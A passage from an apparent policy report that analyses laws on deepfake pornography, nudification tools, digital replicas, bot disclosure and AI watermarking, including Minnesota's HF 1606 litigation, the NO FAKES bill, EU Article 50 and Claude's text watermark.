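There is better evidence on whether the Act's passage discouraged people from making and sharing deepfake pornography. The House passed the bill on April 28, 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a single shock and examined what happened next on 4chan and two unnamed sex forums.

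They counted weekly posts from November 2024 through September 2025 and used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the shock. For each deepfake section of a forum, they combined other pornographic sections of the same forum into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before April 28. They attributed any later gap between the two to the shock. They then repeated the calculation, treating each of the other sections in turn as the affected one, to see how often a gap that large would appear by chance.

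None of the three sites showed a sustained decline in deepfake activity. On the larger of the two unnamed forums, the deepfake section averaged about 737 more posts a week than its comparison, and about 111 more new contributors. The "AI-generated" category on the other forum gained about 103 posts a week. 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where people ask others to make or find images, gained about 3,294 posts. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, and 86% were requests for fake sexual images. The targets were mostly private individuals, such as wives, coworkers and classmates.

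The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence against a decline. The 4chan comparison included too few other boards for any result to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the site was offline for 11 days in April. Activity on the larger unnamed forum started to rise in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Two other categories on the smaller forum, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change.

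Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cannot separate the effect of the Act's passage from that of MrDeepfakes closing. They write in places that the Act's passage caused an increase, but the closure seems a more likely explanation, since the site's users needed somewhere else to go. It is harder to see why a new criminal penalty would make people want more deepfakes.

The data also end more than seven months before platforms had to comply with the takedown rule, so they can't show whether it works. The Act's criminal penalties were in force for only about the last four months of the study, but people evidently kept using these forums during that time despite the threat of prosecution.

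The researchers' notes on the sites suggest that the takedown rule may not reach some of them. The larger unnamed forum has no formal system for removing content, appears to ignore takedown requests and seems to use infrastructure in Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. If such sites stay out of reach, the rule will mainly affect platforms that already try to obey the law. That could still help victims a great deal, because classmates and employers are more likely to see an image on a mainstream site. But any wrongful removals would then happen on the sites where most people post.

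### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* (HF 1606) bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" images with it, doing so on their behalf, or advertising a service that does. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* describes it as the first outright state ban on such tools, though Texas and California also have laws aimed at their operators. The law passed with only one vote against it and took effect on August 1, 2026. Minnesota's lawyers argue that dealing with images only after someone shares them fails to address the source of the problem.

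Minnesota's law defines nudifying an image as altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that person. The law uses the state criminal code's definition of intimate parts. In the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), the term includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and "breast of a human being", so the law can cover images that most people would not call nude.

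The ban exempts tools that require "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment by a human creator. This protects someone who edits a picture by hand, so HF 1606 is not technology-neutral. Helping to produce the same image can be legal or illegal, depending on how much work the user did. The distinction is already blurred, because Photoshop, the state's example of a permitted tool, can now edit a picture from a short text prompt.

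The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 from the company for each unlawful access, download or use. People depicted in the images can also sue the company for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. HF 1606 doesn't penalize the user who typed the request. Other laws can punish that user, but Minnesota points out that more than half of victims don't know who made the images.

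HF 1606 appears to impose strict liability, because it does not say that the company must have known about the image or been careless. If users of an image editor make 10,000 attempts to nudify someone and its filters stop 99.9% of them, the ten that get through could still expose the editor's owner to $5 million in penalties. That gives the owner a good reason to block many harmless requests too. A hobbyist who puts an app online faces the same maximum penalty as xAI.

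The statute also has no exception for consent. As written, a shop could break the law by offering a virtual fitting room that takes a photo of a customer in jeans and realistically shows her in a swimsuit, even at her request. There are no reports of Minnesota pursuing such a case, and a sensible attorney general wouldn't, but the shop would have to rely on the attorney general's judgment.

### xAI's lawsuit

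xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It objects that the law has no exception for images with political, artistic, scientific or medical value, that it covers consensual images and images without nudity, and that it punishes companies whose rules forbid nudification and who enforce those rules. One of its examples is a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

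Minnesota replies that the ban leaves people free to create the same image by other means. Someone who wants the strongman image can make it in Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The state compares this to a court decision on software that breaks DVD copy protection, in which a teacher could show the same film clip with an ordinary DVD player. The argument works well enough for the nude photograph but is less convincing for satire, because the AI tool lets people without a designer's skills make political cartoons, and many of them would be excluded if they had to learn Photoshop.

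Minnesota also says that the law exempts parody, because parody is not realistic enough for anyone to take as fact. This misreads the law's definition, under which the test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene took place. A picture of a bare-chested governor wrestling a dragon is obviously a joke, but viewers could still think the chest is his. It is uncertain whether a man's chest counts as a "breast", and Minnesota suggests that the federal court ask the state's supreme court what "intimate part" means if it needs to know.

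The state accepts the broad reading for images without nudity. Its lawyers write that the law does not apply to a photo of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo, but does apply when AI puts a fully clothed person in one. They argue that the harm comes from exposing a part of the body that someone chose to cover. This fairly describes what happens to victims, but the argument holds only if the person did not consent, and HF 1606 applies whether or not they did.

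Minnesota's argument from numbers is stronger. Because xAI has brought a facial challenge, it has to prove substantial overbreadth. The company reports that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it gives no comparable figures for lawful images that the ban would prevent. The state also argues that Grok is a tool and not speech, so xAI has no free-speech right of its own at stake, and that the company can't speak for users whose conduct its own rules prohibit.

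The state defends strict liability by arguing that xAI clearly knows how to detect illegal uses and has failed to stop them. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the law should treat a careful company the same way.

Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) condemns nudify apps but calls Minnesota's HF 1606 "ridiculously overbroad". It notes that child sexual abuse material was already illegal, and that the state's older law against sharing private sexual images survived strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* because it was much narrower.

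Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, so the law remains in force during the lawsuit. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He also thought xAI would not have waited almost three months to sue if it had really feared irreparable harm. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. No court has yet decided whether HF 1606 restricts too much speech.

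xAI says it disabled nudification in Grok for users in Minnesota and added location controls, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10% (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). These changes are the clearest effect of the state's nudification law so far, though some of the added moderation may have affected lawful edits. The figure doesn't separate those edits from the images Minnesota wanted to stop, and it comes from a company with an interest in showing that the law is a burden. The changes also made it harder for xAI to argue that it needed an emergency order.

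xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit on the day of the ruling. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the case may settle what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable. The appeals court could also avoid the question by upholding Frank's decision on the ground that xAI waited too long, much as it ruled in February on Minnesota's election deepfake law.

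## Ownership of voice and likeness

Election deepfake laws and intimate-image laws each deal with one kind of fake. Some legislatures are trying to give people a more general right over realistic imitations of their voice and appearance, whatever the imitation is about. The main American proposal, the NO FAKES bill, would let anyone sue over a digital replica of themselves published without their permission. It is not yet law, so its effects on ordinary activity can only be predicted.

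### The older right of publicity

Most American states already recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or likeness. Traditionally it has applied only to overtly commercial uses such as advertising and merchandise, according to FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. A company needs permission to put an actor's photograph on a cereal box, but a newspaper can print the same photograph beside a story about the actor without it.

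The right of publicity does not depend on technology. In the 1980s, an advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial. When she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California.

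The United States has no federal right of publicity. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman describes the existing protections as a patchwork of state statutes, unfair competition claims, contracts and trademarks. Celebrities are increasingly using trademarks against AI imitations, and Lionel Richie filed four trademark applications in June 2026. These protections work badly when a fake isn't used to sell something else. "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that used AI to imitate Drake and The Weeknd, was not an advertisement, and copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a singer's voice. In July 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas.

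The No AI FRAUD bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2024, would have gone much too far. It covered any imitation or "approximation" of a person that someone created or altered even partly with digital technology. Reason's *AI Fraud Act Could Outlaw Parodies, Political Cartoons, and More* pointed out that this would include recording your own impression of President Biden on a phone and posting it. Congress did not pass the bill.

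### What NO FAKES would do

The current NO FAKES bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a digital replica as a new, "computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily recognise as a particular person's voice or appearance. The replica must show a performance the person never gave, or materially alter the fundamental character of one they did give. The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a right they could use against any unauthorised publication of their replica, commercial or otherwise. Making a replica and keeping it private would not break the law.

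The right would last for life and for 10 years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, by showing that the person's voice or likeness had been in authorised public use during the previous two years. The Senate Judiciary Committee added that the commercial availability of a film or recording counts as use, so an actor's heirs could keep renewing as long as one of the old films was on sale.

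A living person could not sell the right, or lose it in bankruptcy, but could license it for up to 10 years. A licence would have to be in writing and signed, with a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses. A child's licence would be limited to five years and would need a court's approval. These rules would not apply to licences under a union agreement that addresses replicas. EFF and nine other groups warn that a background actor could sign the right away in a release on set, or an ordinary person by clicking through a platform's terms of service. The rule about intended uses should invalidate the vaguest of these agreements, but the bill doesn't define "reasonably specific".

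Platforms would have to remove reported replicas as soon as "technologically and practically feasible". Sites that mainly host user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match a reported file's digital fingerprint. Unlike the Take It Down Act, NO FAKES penalises false reports, with at least $25,000 for a sender who knew the report was wrong or failed to consider the exceptions in good faith. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) objected that the previous version didn't require this good-faith review to be reasonable. The 2026 text still doesn't, so a politician who sincerely but unreasonably believed that a joke about him wasn't satire could probably report it without penalty.

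The sponsors also added a counter-notice, which Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* presents as a protection for free speech. Filing one is much harder than reporting a video. The person reporting the video can sign electronically, but the person who posted it has to sign on paper in front of a notary, give an address, state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform can then restore the video after at least 14 days but doesn't have to. A satirist would give up anonymity by filing a counter-notice and might lose it even without filing, because a right holder could get a subpoena for a poster's identity from a court clerk without a judge first considering whether the claim had merit.

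An individual who knowingly published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company at least $25,000. Someone who unknowingly reposted such a replica could avoid liability by removing it promptly on finding out. A platform would owe at least $25,000 per work if it had made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules, and could owe up to $750,000 if it hadn't. EFF cites the larger figure as the risk a platform takes when it judges whether something is satire. A platform that generally complied would probably face the smaller figure, but EFF is right that the bill doesn't protect judgements about satire. It limits damages for a platform that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed the replica was a parody.

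The bill excludes several uses of replicas:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is relevant to the story;
- documentary, historical or biographical portrayals of people as themselves;
- "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- fleeting or negligible uses.

These exclusions do not apply to sexually explicit replicas. A disclaimer would not be a defence under NO FAKES, so satirists would not get the kind of exemption for labelled work that California's election law offered.

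The Cato Institute argues that this list leaves out some kinds of lawful speech. Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries, quoted in Reason, made a related objection to an earlier version, that a list gives certainty about the uses it includes but lacks the flexibility of fair use. For example, a comic audio drama in which an AI Elvis runs a laundromat, with no satirical point, does not obviously fit anything on the list.

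The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). Its supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms (S&P Global, 2026). On September 30, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. He asked whether it might apply to satire from The Onion or to AI videos like those President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". To pass the bill, the Senate would now need Cruz to withdraw his objection or would have to hold an ordinary vote.

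### Four test cases

FIRE criticised the 2025 version of the bill by imagining a fourth-grade teacher who faces thousands of dollars in damages for showing her class an AI-made video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 version excludes accredited nonprofit educational institutions acting without a commercial purpose, in clause (c)(4)(D), and their employees acting within their jobs, in clause (c)(4)(E). These clauses should protect the teacher, although the bill doesn't define "accredited", and not every American elementary school has formal accreditation. A tutor who posts the same video on YouTube would have to rely on the exclusion for historical portrayals in (c)(5)(A)(ii), which doesn't apply if the video creates the false impression that Reagan really took part, as it easily could for fourth graders.

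The right to Reagan's likeness might have no owner. He died in 2004, so under clause (b)(2)(D)(iv) his heirs would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show authorised public use of his likeness in the two years before its enactment. Sales of his old films would probably meet the public-use requirement. If the heirs registered and kept renewing, the right could last until 2074.

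A human impressionist falls outside the definition in (a)(2), because a person doing a perfect Trump voice is not "computer-generated". Recording the act on a phone shouldn't change that, which is a big improvement on No AI FRAUD. The definition is less clear if the impressionist uses software. Correcting the pitch of a few notes probably doesn't make a voice computer-generated, but using a voice converter, which keeps the performer's timing and replaces the sound, probably does. The bill doesn't specify where the line falls between the two. An impressionist whose voice counts as computer-generated would need the satire exclusion in (c)(5)(A)(iii), and an impression that people enjoy only because it is accurate may not be satire or parody.

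A biographical film can use an actor in heavy make-up without creating a digital replica. If the studio uses visual effects to put the subject's real face on the actor, it probably does create one, and the film then depends on (c)(5)(A)(ii) for protection. This clause allows "some degree of fictionalization" without specifying how much. It doesn't protect the film if the replica gives the false impression that the subject took part, which is a risk when a film cuts between recreated scenes and real archive footage. An on-screen caption might prevent that impression, but under (e)(4) a disclaimer is not a defence. It is unclear whether a court could still consider the caption as evidence of what viewers believed.

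Music is a bigger problem for these films. The exclusion doesn't cover a replica in a musical recording that accompanies a film, except where the First Amendment protects the use. A filmmaker who recreates a dead singer's voice for the concert scenes in a film about her would therefore have to rely on the First Amendment.

A singer who naturally sounds like a star is safe under (a)(2) as long as she does the singing herself, because her voice isn't computer-generated. But if she trains an AI model on her own recordings and releases songs made with it, the voice would be computer-generated, and listeners might readily identify it as the star's. Clause (e)(3) protects "purely coincidental" resemblance, but only if the other person has not achieved public recognition or their voice has no commercial value. A star has public recognition and a commercially valuable voice, so the clause wouldn't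 protect the singer. She could argue under (c)(3)(B) that she didn't know she had made a replica of anyone else, but this would get harder once the star's record company, which could also sue, had written to her.

Something similar has already happened without NO FAKES. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. The company said the voice was a different actress's natural speaking voice.

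Video game makers have a similar worry about lifelike characters they have invented. According to Mondaq, the Entertainment Software Association wrote to the Senate that the bill created a threatening level of uncertainty. Clause (e)(3) should resolve this worry for a background character who happens to look like someone who isn't famous, but not for one who looks like a film star.

### Tennessee and Denmark

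Tennessee's ELVIS Act has been in force since July 1, 2024. It added voices to the state's existing right of publicity, and its definition of a voice includes a simulation, whether or not a computer made it. The Act's wording could therefore cover a tribute singer who releases a convincing record, even though NO FAKES would not. The right lasts for 10 years after death and then for as long as someone keeps using it commercially, without the 70-year limit in NO FAKES.

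The ELVIS Act exempts satire, parody, criticism and news only to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. This adds little to the protection satirists already had under the Constitution, and they may need a court to decide whether they qualify. NO FAKES would preserve state laws on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, including the ELVIS Act, so a performer who complied with the federal law could still lose a case in Tennessee.

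Other countries are also giving people shown in fakes more remedies. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) covers 409 laws, proposals and policies on harmful online information. It finds that new activity since 2023 has increasingly focused on victims' rights, duties for platforms and ways of tracing where content came from.

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to add a right to one's own voice and likeness to the country's copyright law, though a person's face is not a creative work. The draft would require consent to publish a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice, during their life and for 50 years after death. It would take effect on March 31, 2026, if parliament passed it. Like the NO FAKES Act, it covers ordinary people as well as performers.

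The Danish draft exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. The exemption would spare Danish satirists the constitutional argument they might have to win in Tennessee, but they could lose its protection if enough people believed the imitation was real.

### Victims, satirists and the cost of a lawsuit

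Performers want a right in their voices partly because they fear losing work to copies of themselves. During the 2023 actors' strike, Fran Drescher, then president of the actors' union, said its members were "in jeopardy of being replaced by machines". A fake advertisement for a dental plan used Tom Hanks's face. According to TV Technology's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act*, broadcasters worry about cloned news anchors because viewers tend to trust a familiar face.

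The case for protecting ordinary people is at least as strong. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school's athletic director had made it with AI. The principal received threats and went on leave. He could sue the person who made the recording for defamation, but Section 230 generally prevents such claims against the platforms that carry it. Section 230 doesn't block intellectual property claims, and NO FAKES would count as an intellectual property law, so a platform that refused a victim's request to remove the recording would risk damages. The $5,000 minimum would help people who can't prove a financial loss, and they might be able to find a lawyer because winning plaintiffs would recover attorney's fees.

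A winning defendant would recover fees only if the court found that the plaintiff had not sued in good faith. A student who posted an AI parody of a senator could win her case and still owe her own lawyer far more than the $5,000 she had stood to lose. Reason made the same point about No AI FRAUD, saying that only people who could afford to go to court would be able to use its First Amendment defence. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the record industry's trade association, the RIAA, cites the White House's recommendation that a replica law have clear exceptions for parody, satire and news. Clearer wording would discourage some weak claims, but defendants would still have to pay to fight the rest.

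The exclusions in NO FAKES improve on No AI FRAUD's defence by having some effect before anyone goes to court. A person who reports a replica has to consider them and state a good-faith belief that they don't apply. The bill doesn't specify which side has to prove in court that a video is satire, but courts usually leave that to the person relying on the exception.

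## Bot disclosure, AI labels and age checks

Laws on deepfakes and digital replicas restrict what people may publish. Disclosure laws are milder as written, because they let people publish almost anything as long as others can find out that a machine was involved. Age-check laws let adults use a service once they have shown that they are adults. But both kinds of law require someone to tell people from machines or adults from children, and people who are misclassified bear the consequences. Branum predicts that people will have to prove they are human, and a bill that California considered in 2018 might have led to something similar.

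### California's bot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. Under this definition, someone who schedules posts in advance or sets up an automatic holiday reply isn't running a bot.

The law also applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, and is trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote. It therefore allows a bot to post poems under a human name, and it allows a bot to sell shoes if the bot clearly discloses that it is a bot.

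The bill was originally much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2018 version, *SB 1001* (2018), describes a ban on using undisclosed bots to mislead people on any subject. Platforms would have had to let users report suspected bots, respond quickly and send regular reports to the state's attorney general. EFF says they would have had 72 hours to decide whether to remove a reported account or label it as a bot.

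Supporters pointed to bots that had spread disinformation during the 2016 election and around school shootings, according to CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018). These were real problems, but the reporting system would have dealt with them poorly. In an April letter, EFF (2018) pointed out that the bill covered bots so convincing that a reasonable person couldn't recognise them, yet expected platforms to recognise them.

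Platforms can guess whether an account is a bot from its internet address, mouse movements or typing rhythm. They can misidentify people who use privacy tools such as Tor, or who dictate their posts because of a disability. EFF predicted that platforms would demand identification from people who wanted to challenge a wrong decision, which would end their anonymity.

Even a fairly accurate detector would have mistaken many people for bots. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people. It would flag 475 of the 500 bots, but also 475 of the 9,500 people, so half of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

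The result depends on how common bots are among the accounts the platform checks. If 1% were bots, about 84% of the flagged accounts would belong to people. If the platform checked only reported accounts and half of those were bots, that share would fall to 5%. User reports could therefore make flags much more accurate, but only if users reported honestly. EFF expected trolls to report their opponents, as they already did under other platform rules.

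Legislators removed the reporting system and limited the ban to commerce and elections. State Senator Bob Hertzberg, the bill's author, told CapRadio that he had narrowed it to address concerns while keeping its central proposal. EFF welcomed the result. The prediction that many people would be mislabelled was never tested, because the rule that might have caused this never took effect.

The ban covers deceptive sales bots on sites of any size, including small forums, although EFF also praised the final law for covering only platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That figure appears in the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses only in a clause that places no duty on those platforms' service providers.

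Narrowing SB 1001 also made it harder to enforce. No platform has to look for bots, and the law contains no penalty or enforcement procedure of its own, so anyone who wants to use it must find the person behind an account and prove what they intended. The law probably does little to inconvenience people, but it may also affect few bots.

A 2025 proposal would have moved back towards the broader approach. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 410* describes a bill requiring a bot to identify itself before any interaction, whatever its purpose. The bill defined bots to include accounts whose posts are substantially all "the result of generative artificial intelligence". Someone who writes every post in Vietnamese and has a chatbot translate it into English might fit that definition, and so have to announce that they were a bot.

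### The ticket law that covers people

Another law about bots has already been applied to people. The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act became law in 2016, after fans complained that software was buying up seats before they could. Its main provision bars "any person" from getting around a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase, and doesn't mention software.

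In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. The agency alleges that the company used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, some under invented names and some bought from other people, along with thousands of card numbers and disguised internet addresses. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, the company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets.

The broker had sued the FTC a month earlier. Key Investment Group's *Complaint* (2025) says that its employees log in, type each security code by hand and wait in Ticketmaster's online queue, often for hours. The company says they keep many accounts open at once, that this is normal in the trade, and that Ticketmaster knew and approved. The complaint also quotes a 2017 FTC blog post saying that the Act "outlaws the use of computer software like bots". Key Investment Group's *Defendants’ Motion to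 Dismiss* (2025) argues that the law is, at best, unconstitutionally vague for anyone who doesn't use a bot.

Chief Judge George Russell of the US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected these arguments on April 28, 2026. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he wrote that the statute "unambiguously applies to 'any person'" and that an Act's title can't narrow its text. He also reasoned that people working together can cause the same harm as software. He did not find the broker liable, and he left for later in the case whether it got around any security measure and whether Ticketmaster encouraged it. In May the FTC asked him to reconsider his refusal to end the broker's constitutional challenge, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

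It's debatable whether this is spillover. The broker cites a 2016 Senate report that describes the targets as scalpers who use software. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the Act, and Senator Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, told the court that they never thought it was confined to bots. A legislator's account of her intentions a decade later is weaker evidence than a report from the time, but the Act's wording supports her account. Congress defined the forbidden conduct without naming a tool, and a technology-neutral rule like this will naturally cover people who do the same thing by hand.

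Key Investment Group claims that under the FTC's reading, anyone who buys tickets with more than one account breaks the law. This is an opponent's description of the FTC's position, but the Act sets no minimum number of tickets, so it could arguably cover a mother who borrows her husband's account to buy a seventh seat for the family. The FTC could collect a civil penalty only if it showed that she knew, or should have known, that this was illegal.

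Enforcement so far has concerned much bigger operations. The broker Elite Events employed hundreds of human buyers, many of them abroad, and used 75 accounts to get 277 tickets to a Metallica concert, according to the FTC. It settled for $300,000 because it couldn't afford the full penalty of more than $10.7 million. In October 2026 the Justice Department sued Reps and Company, which it accuses of buying more than 18 million tickets, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026).

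The FTC is also suing Ticketmaster for allegedly letting brokers evade its limits, and a judge refused to dismiss the case in September (Houghton 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). If the FTC wins, ticket sellers will have more reason to block unusual purchases. They might then block some fans who share a card or an internet connection, though this is only a guess.

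### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers content rather than accounts. Under Article 50(2), which began to apply on August 2, 2026, companies that provide AI systems must add software-detectable marks to the text, images, audio and video those systems generate. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Article 50(4) separately requires people and organisations that use the systems to tell the public about certain content.

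The case for marking is that convincing fakes help people commit fraud. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. A reliable mark might let a bank, a newspaper or a phone warn people about such material without anyone having to judge whether it looks fake.

Both duties have exceptions. Providers don't have to mark output to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The European Commission gives grammar correction as its example of standard editing, according to *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026). Translation is harder to classify because it replaces every word but is supposed to preserve the meaning.

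The duty to disclose AI-written text is narrower still. According to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, a guide by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a human has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print a chatbot-written article without a label once an editor has checked and approved it. For deepfakes in satire or art, Article 50 allows a less intrusive disclosure.

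### How a watermark gets into plain text

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from its AI model Claude to comply with Article 50. Around 190 organisations signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling. Only 82 of them, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, signed the section on marking, according to GeekWire.

The watermark is a pattern in the model's word choices, not a hidden character or a visible notice. A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, from several candidates. Often two or more would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, and the model picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key, combined with the few preceding words, now replaces the random number used for that pick. The choices still look random to a reader,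 but someone with the key can check whether a passage matches the choices the key would have produced.

A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key puts half of the suitable words at each step into a favoured group, which changes with the preceding words. A human author will pick favoured words about 50% of the time, while a watermarked model might pick them 60% of the time (an invented figure).

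In a 1,000-word text by the model, a detector would find about 600 favoured words. A human author would use about 500 by chance, and rarely over 530 or so, so a count of 600 is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. In a 20-word message, the model would use about 12 favoured words, compared with about 10 for a human author. But a human would use 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so that count would be weak evidence that the model wrote the message.

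Suppose a person writes the 1,000 words and Claude corrects 15 of them. The expected number of favoured words rises from 500 to 501.5, too small a change to detect. If Claude translates the whole text, it chooses every word, and the count rises to about 600. Claude's real method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, is more complex but has the same limits. Anthropic says that proofreading might change too little of a text for the watermark to be detected, while translations do carry a watermark.

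### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Critics objected that Anthropic was marking more than the law required. Stan argued that the watermark applied to "exactly the content the law was written to leave alone", and gave proofreading as the main example. Anthropic's fuller explanation, published the next day, largely answers that example, because a light grammar check leaves little to detect. The same answer does not cover heavier editing. James Padolsey, a programmer quoted in *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* (Tsai, 2026), notes that many people use AI to rewrite text substantially while the ideas and judgement remain their own.

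Translation is probably the hardest case. Someone who writes a careful essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will submit a text marked as thoroughly as one Claude wrote from a single prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a mark means only that Claude may have processed the text, and that Claude may not be the original author. A teacher or employer who sees a positive result may not know this.

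A watermark detector shouldn't share the bias of ordinary AI detectors against non-native writers, because text written without Claude doesn't contain the watermark. The risk is that someone correctly finds that Claude was involved but draws the wrong conclusion about who did the thinking.

Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, rejects the charge that Anthropic has exceeded its legal obligations in any objectionable way. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026), she points out that Article 50 exempts standard editing from the duty to mark but doesn't forbid companies to mark it. If they could mark only text that was entirely AI-generated, she argues, the rule would be almost useless. Her view also has practical support, because if Claude switched off the watermark whenever a user asked for proofreading, anyone who wanted unmarked text could generate it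 first and then ask Claude to proofread it.

Edwards is right about the law, but her advice to writers shows that the burden is real. She suggests that writers are better off not using Claude even partially if a Claude watermark would destroy their reputation. A novelist can follow that advice fairly easily, but it is harder for someone who depends on translation to take part in an English-language profession.

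Anthropic's rollout also affects people outside the EU's authority. The company applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Users can't turn it off. A student in Ohio who asks Claude for help with a letter gets watermarked text because of an EU law, although Anthropic's choice of method is partly responsible.

Fiction writers have said they fear for their reputations, and a developer, Guillaume Meyer, quickly released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Neither shows that the watermark has harmed anyone, such as by causing them to lose a job or fail a course. Edwards cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 which found that no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark, but she expects platforms to start and worries that they will treat a mark as evidence of deception.

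Some other complaints are weaker. The blogger John Gruber objected that changing words to add a watermark must change the meaning. Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary responses from its Gemini chatbot, though ratings are a crude measure of exact meaning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts also rejected claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. The watermark doesn't identify the user, so it doesn't directly threaten anonymity.

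The limited access to the detector is more worrying. Anthropic currently offers it to selected organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions. A university can apply to check a student's essay, but students aren't among the groups listed. Tsai is uncomfortable with convicting someone based on a watermark when false positives are possible and nobody can independently verify the result. Anthropic plans to widen access, which would at least help an accused writer repeat the test.

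Invisible watermarks may be least useful to the people they were meant to protect from fraud, because a scammer can paraphrase the text with another tool or use a model that doesn't add a watermark. Edwards expects ordinary people to go along with automatic labels and unscrupulous people to evade them. Watermarks still have some value, since a lot of misleading material comes from people who take no precautions, but honest users will be the easiest to detect.

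### India's labels and three-hour deadline

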